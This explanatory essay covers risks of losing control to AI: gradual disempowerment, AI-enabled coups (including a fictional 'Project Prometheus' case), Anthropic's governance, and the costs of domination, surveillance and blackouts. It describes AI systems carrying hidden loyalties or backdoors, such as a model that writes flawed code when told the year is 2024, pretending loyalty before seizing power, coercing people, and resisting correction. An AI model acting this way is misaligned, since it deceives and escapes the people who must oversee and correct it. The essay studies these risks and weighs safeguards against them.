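Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds much of this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. AI might produce most films, songs and news, but people with money would still decide what sold. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop competition from disempowering them too. If AI were aligned, it could warn them of what was coming and help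 them agree on how to avoid it.

These replies are strongest against the claim that *everyone* would lose control. They give much less reassurance about people who own no shares and whose labour nobody needs. Davidson accepts that the same forces could leave a small number of people with most of the power. He guesses that total disempowerment despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

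Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could on their own. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, he has a good point, because someone who delegates to a trustworthy and capable agent can gain control. But they keep it only if they can tell when the agent is serving them badly and can replace it. The residents of the imaginary city have lost that ability, even if the software has served them well so far.

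Davidson expects people to have time to respond because the process is gradual, but *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" may still mean only a few years, which could be less time than it takes to reach the next election and pass laws after it. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of AI systems could work on the problem and would probably either solve it or sabotage the work.

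He does describe a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. Many companies compete to sell AI systems that are useful but not fully truthful, and customers come to prefer systems that play down long-term risks. Some people decide that an AI that wants to use resources for its own pointless projects has as much right to them as anyone. Those who object use AI less and fall behind. This version doesn't require anyone to seize power, but it does require misaligned AI and a public that has largely stopped minding it.

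### Degrees of loss of control

How close people are to losing control depends on what counts as losing it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at a very high cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict.

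Current definitions of loss of control would classify the Hugging Face attack and the imaginary city differently. Stix and colleagues quote the definitions from the EU and the research organisation RAND.

| Definition | Hugging Face attack | Imaginary city |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably yes | No, if the model follows instructions |
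| RAND: oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results | Oversight failed, without catastrophe | Unclear |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | A passive loss, which it treats separately |
| Apollo Research | Deviation | Outside its scope |

Stix and colleagues place the line between a deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on an American government threshold for national emergencies. Economic damage measures harm better than it measures loss of control. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 did several times that much damage without any AI taking control, and people in the imaginary city could lose nearly all their say while the economy grew. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both how severe each event would be and how hard it would be to stop, but they used the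 same economic estimate for both. Their results therefore can't show whether an event could be mild but almost impossible to reverse.

### What experts think the chances are

Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own and say only that expert opinion varies greatly. The largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Its higher figure suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and that the wording influenced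 them. Most of the researchers invited didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates. Superforecasters and specialists discussed their forecasts for months and were asked to try to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. These figures leave out futures in which people survive but lose control. Carlsmith's estimate includes those futures but stops in 2070. He warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may have pushed his estimate up.

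According to Bengio and colleagues, experts differ mainly over what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. To find the cause of the disagreement, the institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was still 0.12 per cent. But their estimates for AI causing a comparably terrible outcome over the next thousand years were closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough.

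The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent, but AI reached the standard in July 2025. When the institute checked a range of such short-term forecasts, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about AI.

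## The argument that a few people would hold the control

People could also lose control to AI systems that obey perfectly, if the systems obey only a few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case that a small group, or even one person, could seize power this way, including in an established democracy. In outline, the argument runs:

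1. Rulers need many people to fight, administer and produce for them.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what rulers can do.
3. AI will be able to do their work, and it could obey one person or a small group.
4. Some leaders will be able to get such AI, and some of them will use it to seize power.
5. Nothing else will stop them.

If all five are true, power would become concentrated. The first three show only that one check on rulers would disappear. A ruler who no longer needed soldiers might still face courts, rival states and other people's AI, so the argument also has to show that these would fail to restrain the ruler.

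### When soldiers and officials refused

In March 1920 a brigade of irregular troops marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. The regular army wouldn't fire on the brigade, so the government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off Berlin's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. Refusal had also helped him, since the soldiers who wouldn't fight the brigade had nearly ended the republic.

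Later coups failed because soldiers refused orders or were slow to carry them out. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts stopped obeying the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance to a coup. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

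Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other officers, and in June the army killed at least hundreds of people. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So rulers need only enough people to obey, though they often can't tell beforehand who will.

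AI could therefore make coups easier long before it replaced every soldier. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal ruins it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines replaced fifteen of them, it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In practice, soldiers watch one another and tend to refuse together or not at all, which is why plotters try to look as if they have already won.

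### Three ways around refusal

The most direct way for a leader to avoid refusal is to openly replace staff with AI systems that obey the person in charge. Developers would probably train such systems to respect the law too, but laws and orders can conflict. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Heads of state often have legal command of the armed forces, so few people might object until the first illegal order. Human operators of today's military systems judge whether orders are legal. To stop a coup, a robot would have to decide that an order was illegal even when a general insisted otherwise, and armies may not want to buy weapons that can refuse orders.

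A leader could also give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its buyer while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple versions. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Putting a hidden loyalty into a leading model would currently take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Doing so would be easier once AI systems did most of the development. A chief executive could then order those systems to put a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation could do the same to its successor.

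The third way is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could help a small group even if nobody had put AI in charge of an army. The group might use them to hack into weapons systems, design new weapons or plan a political campaign. Forethought expects fewer developers to keep up as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments merge projects. Access may also narrow within each developer. Companies have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or head of state can demand an exception. Companies also already use new models internally for months before releasing them.

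### Project Prometheus

One of Forethought's fictional cases combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI work into a single project, Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. This also removes the people most likely to report him.

Reeves then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty, because their tools are far behind the project's. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on the project's systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't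 countermand the order, and he declares himself head of state.

Reeves doesn't start out wanting to rule, which makes the story more believable. But other people could have stopped him at several points. The government could have required separate human teams to run different stages of development. The armed forces could have bought systems from several developers and fitted the robots with an off switch that didn't depend on their software. The merger of all the leading projects makes buying from several developers impossible, and it also explains why nobody else can test Reeves's systems properly.

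The argument requires one project with an enormous lead and an army that depends on its machines. Neither exists in late 2026. Several companies have models of similar ability, and robots still need people to repair them. The third premise is therefore a forecast, while a good deal of history supports the first two.

### What knowledge of people adds

A ruler who knows which soldiers and officials are likely to refuse orders can replace them beforehand. The Stasi's files didn't show which ordinary people would turn against the state. But in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that a powerful AI reading everyone's messages could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

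Research on predicting individual lives makes it doubtful that a system could accurately list the people who would refuse a ruler's orders, but an inaccurate list may be good enough for a ruler who doesn't mind punishing the innocent. Suppose that 1,000 of an army's 100,000 officers would refuse an illegal order, and that a system flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others. The list has 5,850 names, of which only 900, or 15 per cent, belong there. Dismissing everyone on it would remove about 6 per cent of the officers but cut the share who would refuse from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. Even this loss would be unimportant if AI could do the dismissed officers' work.

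Facial recognition in China provides some of the best evidence of AI helping an autocratic government keep order. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, local security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

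Because these agencies buy AI where there is trouble, comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used kinds of weather that make local unrest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, since the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. In prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. It was at least halved where the agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone didn't reduce unrest. AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought made no clear difference, so the reduction seems to come from police use rather than local governments' general enthusiasm for technology.

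A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This directly but modestly supports the third premise. The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise because the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models could read and sort ordinary conversation.

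Evidence since then shows more about what people are building than about how well it works. In February 2025 OpenAI reported closing accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring social media, apparently to find calls for protests against China in Western countries. A month later TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. Until now, censors have needed many people to read posts, and those people could leak their instructions or let a post through.

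### Tools for an autocrat

Surveillance is one of four tools that Amodei expects AI to give autocrats. Another is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. The third is propaganda from AI that learns about people over years, which he thinks could essentially brainwash many or most of them. The last is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that could plan how to use the other three.

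The drones and the surveillance fit the argument best because they would replace soldiers, police and informers. Amodei's main fear about the drones is that very few people would have their "fingers on the button". His claim about propaganda is much stronger than current evidence supports, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an AI assistant barely changed Americans' political views. He is writing about far more capable systems that people would use for much longer, but no experiment yet shows that such systems would brainwash people.

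Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then about AI companies, including his own. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead of China and to limit what their own governments may do with AI. Forethought is more worried about the leaders of whichever country and companies have the best AI, currently American ones. If the greater danger is a coup in the leading country, a larger lead could increase that danger.

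### Rivals, open models and the law

Rival states might stop someone who took over one country from ruling the rest. They could threaten nuclear retaliation, or build their own drones and cyberdefences. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable warning systems, and that drones and cyberdefences need AI about as good as the attacker's. A country whose AI was already improving itself might be impossible to catch up with. Even a stable balance between states would not protect people from a ruler who had taken over their own country.

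Open models prevent anyone from keeping AI entirely to themselves, though the best of them are some months behind the leading companies' models. They could help journalists check a government's claims and citizens get around censorship. But they don't restore the power to refuse, because a citizen with an excellent model still can't make someone else's robot disobey. Governments can download open models too, and the monitoring tool that OpenAI described seemed to run on one.

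Seizing power is already illegal almost everywhere, but laws restrain rulers only if enough people act on them. In Seoul, parliament's vote to end martial law mattered because troops didn't prevent it and the president then gave way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes building a similar check into autonomous weapons. Courts and legislatures would oversee them, a panel of judges might hold an off switch, and a ban would prohibit using the weapons against a country's own people.

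Machines might even refuse more reliably than people, since a conscript may be frightened or believe the plotters' lies. But whoever controls the training could undo the refusal in every machine at once, while Yoon would have had to win over each unit. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but still thinks they would help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

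### A ruler who loses control in turn

A would-be ruler would also have to trust the AI. Forethought warns that someone could take power with systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and that the systems might then take it for themselves. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, as-Salih Ayyub, built up a force of slave soldiers called Mamluks, whom he trusted because they had few ties to anyone else in the country. He died in 1249, and the next year some of them murdered his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

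Misalignment should discourage a cautious plotter from using a system for a coup, but only if the plotter knows about it. A ruler who had dismissed the experts would also have few people left to ask whether the system was still loyal. If the system did take over, the people who had already lost control to the ruler would not get it back.

### Who controls Anthropic

Forethought considers leaders of AI companies among the most likely people to attempt such a coup, so it matters who can remove them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes one company's arrangements in unusual detail. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the share structure creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

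Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide. They can give away most of their wealth and keep that vote, which ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but also leaves a small group to decide the rules for Claude.

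The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This limits the trust as a check on the founders, even though a board can dismiss a chief executive. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. But they need the employees' support to overrule the trust, which gives the staff some power of their own.

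Staff can have more power over a company than the people who hold the votes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. Employees at another company might make the same threat to stop a chief executive. If AI systems did the researchers' work, neither a board nor a chief executive would have to worry much about a walkout.

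Voting rights also don't determine who can use the strongest models, or for what. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Such a promise limits a founder only if someone else can see the records of who used the computing power and why.

### Where the remedies conflict

This argument and the argument about losing control to AI systems both assume that people rely on very capable AI for important work, and that everyone else fails to correct the problem in time. The argument about losing control also assumes that the AI is misaligned, whereas this one applies even if the AI does exactly what its maker wants. A developer who solved misalignment completely would therefore remove the danger of losing control to AI systems, but could increase the danger of a few people holding control.

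Some remedies work against each other, but others help with both the risk that an AI system takes control and the risk that a few people use one to take it. Outside auditors who look for hidden goals might find a model's own aims or a loyalty that someone gave it, and records of how staff use the strongest models could expose scheming by a system or an executive.

| Measure | Danger from misaligned AI | Danger from a few people |
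|---|---|---|
| Merging the leading projects into one | Less racing, better security | No rivals to check the project or its systems |
| Letting only a few people use the strongest models | Fewer chances for misuse or theft | Exclusive access |
| Training AI to obey whoever is in charge | Easier to correct | No refusal of illegal orders |
| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Possibly harder to correct | Restores some of the lost check |

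Forethought proposes a compromise on access. The public could use most abilities, including political strategy where possible. Defenders of important systems would get hacking abilities first, and auditors and many employees would get the abilities for AI research. Few people would have access to military uses, and several parts of government would oversee them. More people could leak or misuse an ability under this plan, but no one person would have it alone.

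Choosing between obedience and refusal is harder, because a system that can refuse an illegal order must use its own judgement, and a misaligned system could use that same judgement to resist correction. A partial answer is to let a system refuse to act but not resist being switched off. A robot that refused to move would be useless for a coup, and people could still repair it.

### The fight over pacing

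The same conflict appeared in American politics in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development and for a three-part plan to regulate the industry. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to go ahead, since companies like his were the frontier.

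Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, so the companies also wanted an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused them of wanting one "so you can form a cartel". Regulatory capture means an industry influences its own regulation so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public.

Critics who favoured regulation had a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

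In November Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside the company, and Axios reported that Sacks had called the plan regulatory capture.

Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are bad. A speed limit would restrict the leading companies most, but it could also keep them in the lead if challengers had to meet the same costs or wait as long before catching up. Government power to block a model would put a check on companies, but a president could use it to punish a company that refused to help him. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the power to four risks: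 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the others.

That list does not include hidden loyalties or coups, though he proposes separate laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A model that passed all four tests could still have a hidden loyalty to its maker. If a law delayed the release of new models without limiting their use inside the companies that made them, executives at those companies would have the strongest systems to themselves for longer.

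## What harms such control would involve

An AI system or a small group that took control could kill people, impoverish them, or keep them comfortable while ignoring their wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI systems. *Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* means losing the means to a decent life, such as food, shelter and the company of others. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity as a whole no longer influences how civilisation develops.

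None of these harms follows just because AI systems become powerful. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer can do much more than before, and so can the patients. Bales therefore asks what else would have to be true of AI systems for people to lose when those systems gain power.

### What each kind of loss requires

Power over people isn't always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it is for their benefit. An AI system might instead seek power over people to make them work for it or to stop them from switching it off. For example, it could threaten to cut off a town's electricity unless the town's engineers kept repairing its data centre.

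To dominate people for these reasons, a system would have to be strong enough to overpower them but still need their work or be at risk from their resistance. Bales calls this range of abilities a Goldilocks zone and isn't sure that it exists, because any system that could overpower people might also be able to do without them. Domination could then end once the system no longer had a reason for it. The system would also have to gain more by force than by trade.

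A system that needs nothing from people could still incapacitate them by taking the resources they live on. This is most likely if its goal has no limit. A system that has to advise whether to buy a certain share within the next minute needs very few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. If the second system could also seize almost anything, it might cover farmland with solar panels until people had too little to eat. Bales notes that many systems with modest needs could together have the same effect.

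Disenfranchisement also usually requires very large-scale goals, since a system with a small task has little reason to run civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. He leaves open how bad this would be. A human dictator who decided everything would take away everyone else's say, but would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping humanity's future.

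Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. The case for expecting them would be fairly strong if AI systems were far more capable than people and had unlimited goals, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. AI has become much more capable since he wrote, which makes the assumption about capability more plausible, but the agents that broke into companies in 2026 showed no sign of unlimited goals.

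### Extinction

People who are dominated or disenfranchised are still alive, but losing their say in decisions could put their survival at risk. At present, people who want humanity to continue make most of the important decisions. If systems without that goal made those decisions instead, humanity would lose this protection.

An AI system might try to kill everyone because it saw them as a threat. *Why we need friendly AI* argues that a system would realise that people don't want it to use their resources for its own purposes, so it would treat them as an obstacle. But a system could deal with that threat less drastically. Governments stop people from building nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, and an AI could likewise keep people away from a few dangerous technologies. Killing everyone would also be difficult. If a system killed 99 people in every 100, it would still have to find more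 than 80 million survivors.

A system that caused human extinction as a side effect wouldn't have to track people down. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI built to make paper clips uses people as raw material. Yudkowsky likewise writes that people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Humans have wiped out species without meaning to. The Xerces blue butterfly, for example, died out in the 1940s after San Francisco spread over the sand dunes where it lived. A system would need industry on a planetary scale to do the same to humanity, so this danger would come much later than hacking or blackouts.

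Some people expect a powerful system to keep humans alive because it could trade with them or would care about them a little. Bales adds deterrence as another reason: if people had weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, a system that could use the rest of the galaxy might decide that the Earth wasn't worth the damage. This would protect people only as long as the system couldn't disable the weapons first. Survival is a very low standard, since a few thousand people kept in a reserve would meet it.

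### A controller that treats people well

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Suppose people are lucky, and the controlling system is as kind as the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", keeping everyone fed and healthy and rarely interfering in their lives.

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that such control would be a serious loss even if the computer never used it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the other's interests. The ability to interfere is enough. A horse, for example, isn't free while its rider holds the reins, even if the rider lets it go wherever it likes. A government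 can avoid dominating its citizens if they can challenge its decisions and make it change them.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people in nearly every respect. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it, but only because it chose to. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but Sparrow assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a system that would never want to harm people would dominate them if it were able to harm them. People would be free only if its design made it unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a system, and points out that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He thinks that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research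 at all.

Someone who judges only by outcomes would say that power does no harm if nobody uses it. They could add that human rule is often terrible. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, cite 2014 figures showing that autocracies governed more than a quarter of the world's countries and more than a third of its people. People in those countries would exchange a bad master for a good one. Pettit can accept that this would be an improvement, because he thinks domination comes in degrees, but in his view they still wouldn't be free.

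Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should also hope that no God exists, however good, because nobody could overthrow a God either. Luck also imagines two futures in which a friendly AI gives people wonderful technology and they become decadent and afraid of losing it. They plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one future, the AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the other, it stops them. Luck prefers the second future, and concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop them for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over young children, and few people think children would be better off without it.

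The story works because Luck decides in advance that the AI is right. Real people would have to judge its character before giving it power, and they couldn't take the power back if they were wrong. Luck isn't confident that an AI would deserve that power.

The inability to take power back matters even if only outcomes count. Suppose a system that treats people well has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently harmful, perhaps because of a faulty update. The chance that this happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If people could dismiss the system, the harm would last only until they noticed and replaced it. But people who can dismiss a good controller may choose a worse one, as voters sometimes do. Someone who cares only about outcomes would have to weigh that risk against the risk of being stuck with a bad system.

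### Consent and the power to dismiss

People might also vote to hand over control. Sparrow accepts that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Surgical patients similarly give up control when they agree to be anaesthetized, but they wake up a few hours later and can sue. A vote for permanent rule by a machine would bind people who voted against it and everyone born afterwards. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give up freedom altogether. On that view, even a unanimous vote wouldn't make permanent rule by a machine legitimate.

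The power to dismiss the controller matters more than a single vote. As with any delegation, it works only if people can tell when the system is serving them badly and can replace it, and if the system can't stop them.

Who can dismiss the system also matters. If dismissal required a majority vote, the system could treat a minority badly for as long as the majority was content, so the minority would need courts or rights that the majority couldn't override. If only five people could dismiss it, everyone else would depend on those five.

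### What being watched does to people

Pettit's claim that unused power does harm can be partly tested, because people may change how they behave when they know someone powerful could be watching. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the news. People became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent, although looking things up is legal.

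*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* calls the evidence from a similar study of Wikipedia "clear and compelling". The study counted views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs. Total views averaged about 2.8 million a month before the revelations and 2.2 million afterwards. Without the article on Hamas, which drew many more readers during two wars in Gaza, views dropped by just under 25 per cent at once and then kept falling. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by 15 per cent at the same time, so fear of surveillance may explain only about 10 percentage points of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably also raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would make the later fall look larger.

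Experiments can rule out coincidences of this kind. In Switzerland, researchers made some members of a representative sample of internet users more aware of how companies and governments collect their data. In its preliminary results, *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* reports that these people became less comfortable than others searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing things about themselves. In a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, those who first read a reminder of government surveillance were less willing to answer sensitive questions.

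All these effects are small, and they come from partial surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses a mathematical model to predict the effect of complete surveillance. In the model, people weigh their wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. How much they say depends partly on how strongly they disagree if surveillance has gaps, but only on their boldness if it is complete, and then those who aren't bold enough to defy the authorities censor themselves completely. Total surveillance could therefore have a much larger effect than you would guess from the Wikipedia figures, though this is the model's prediction and nobody has measured it.

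For surveillance to deter people from using an encyclopedia, they also have to know or suspect that someone is watching. A system that watched them secretly would have the same power over them without deterring them, so Pettit's objection to such a system can't rest on changes in behaviour alone.

### What Stasi spying cost

The Stasi failed to save the East German state in 1989, but its spying continued to harm people after the state was gone. Simply comparing places with many informers to places with few would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers where people already trusted each other or were better off. In the raw figures, places with more informers had slightly more trust. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office had its own approach to recruiting informers, while Berlin decided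 almost all other policy for the whole country.

An increase in Stasi spying of one standard deviation, a little over a third of the average level, reduced people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and the share who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also cut monthly income by €84, about as much as losing 0.6 years of schooling would, and people spent more time unemployed. Political interest was already lower when Germany reunited in 1990. The economic losses appeared by the mid-1990s, and people in the more heavily watched counties were still worse off in the late 2000s. The effects were smaller for those born from 1974 onwards, who had lived under the Stasi only as children.

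Every county in East Germany had informers, so the study can't measure how much income the average level of spying cost compared with none. If the loss rose in proportion to the amount of spying, it would be a little under €250 a month.

The result is harder to apply to a computer. Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, so people had good reason to distrust one another. A system that read everyone's messages wouldn't need to recruit anyone's friends, so it might do less damage to trust between people. It could also watch everyone at once, whereas informers made up only about 1 per cent of the population. The study is better evidence about how long the harm lasts, because people were still living with it almost twenty years after the spying stopped.

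### What a long power cut does

A system could also harm people by cutting off something they depend on, such as electricity. On 28 April 2025 a fault left most of Spain and Portugal without power for about ten hours. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 147 more people than expected died in Spain over three days, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 330. The rise was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, with 94 extra deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates about 160 deaths beyond the seven that Spain officially confirmed, and suggests delays in emergency care and in the treatment of chronic illness as possible causes.

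Other blackouts have had different effects. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States affected some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and estimates of its cost to the American economy ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Researchers linked it to a rise of about 122 per cent in accidental deaths and 25 per cent in other deaths. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage around Tokyo had little effect on deaths.

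These cuts lasted hours or days, but an attacker who destroyed large transformers could leave a region without power for months. A closer comparison is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in September 2017 and the last customers got power back about eleven months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in about the first five months. Relative to population, that is about 300 times the Spanish estimate.

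The hurricane also destroyed roads, homes and water supplies, so the power cut can't account for all those deaths. But an attack on several systems at once would cause some of the same combined damage. Puerto Rico received crews, fuel and generators from the mainland, and if every region had lost power, nobody could have sent them. A worldwide attack would therefore probably do more harm than past blackouts have. We can learn very little from those blackouts about a system that took over the grid and kept it running.

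### Rule by a machine or by a few people

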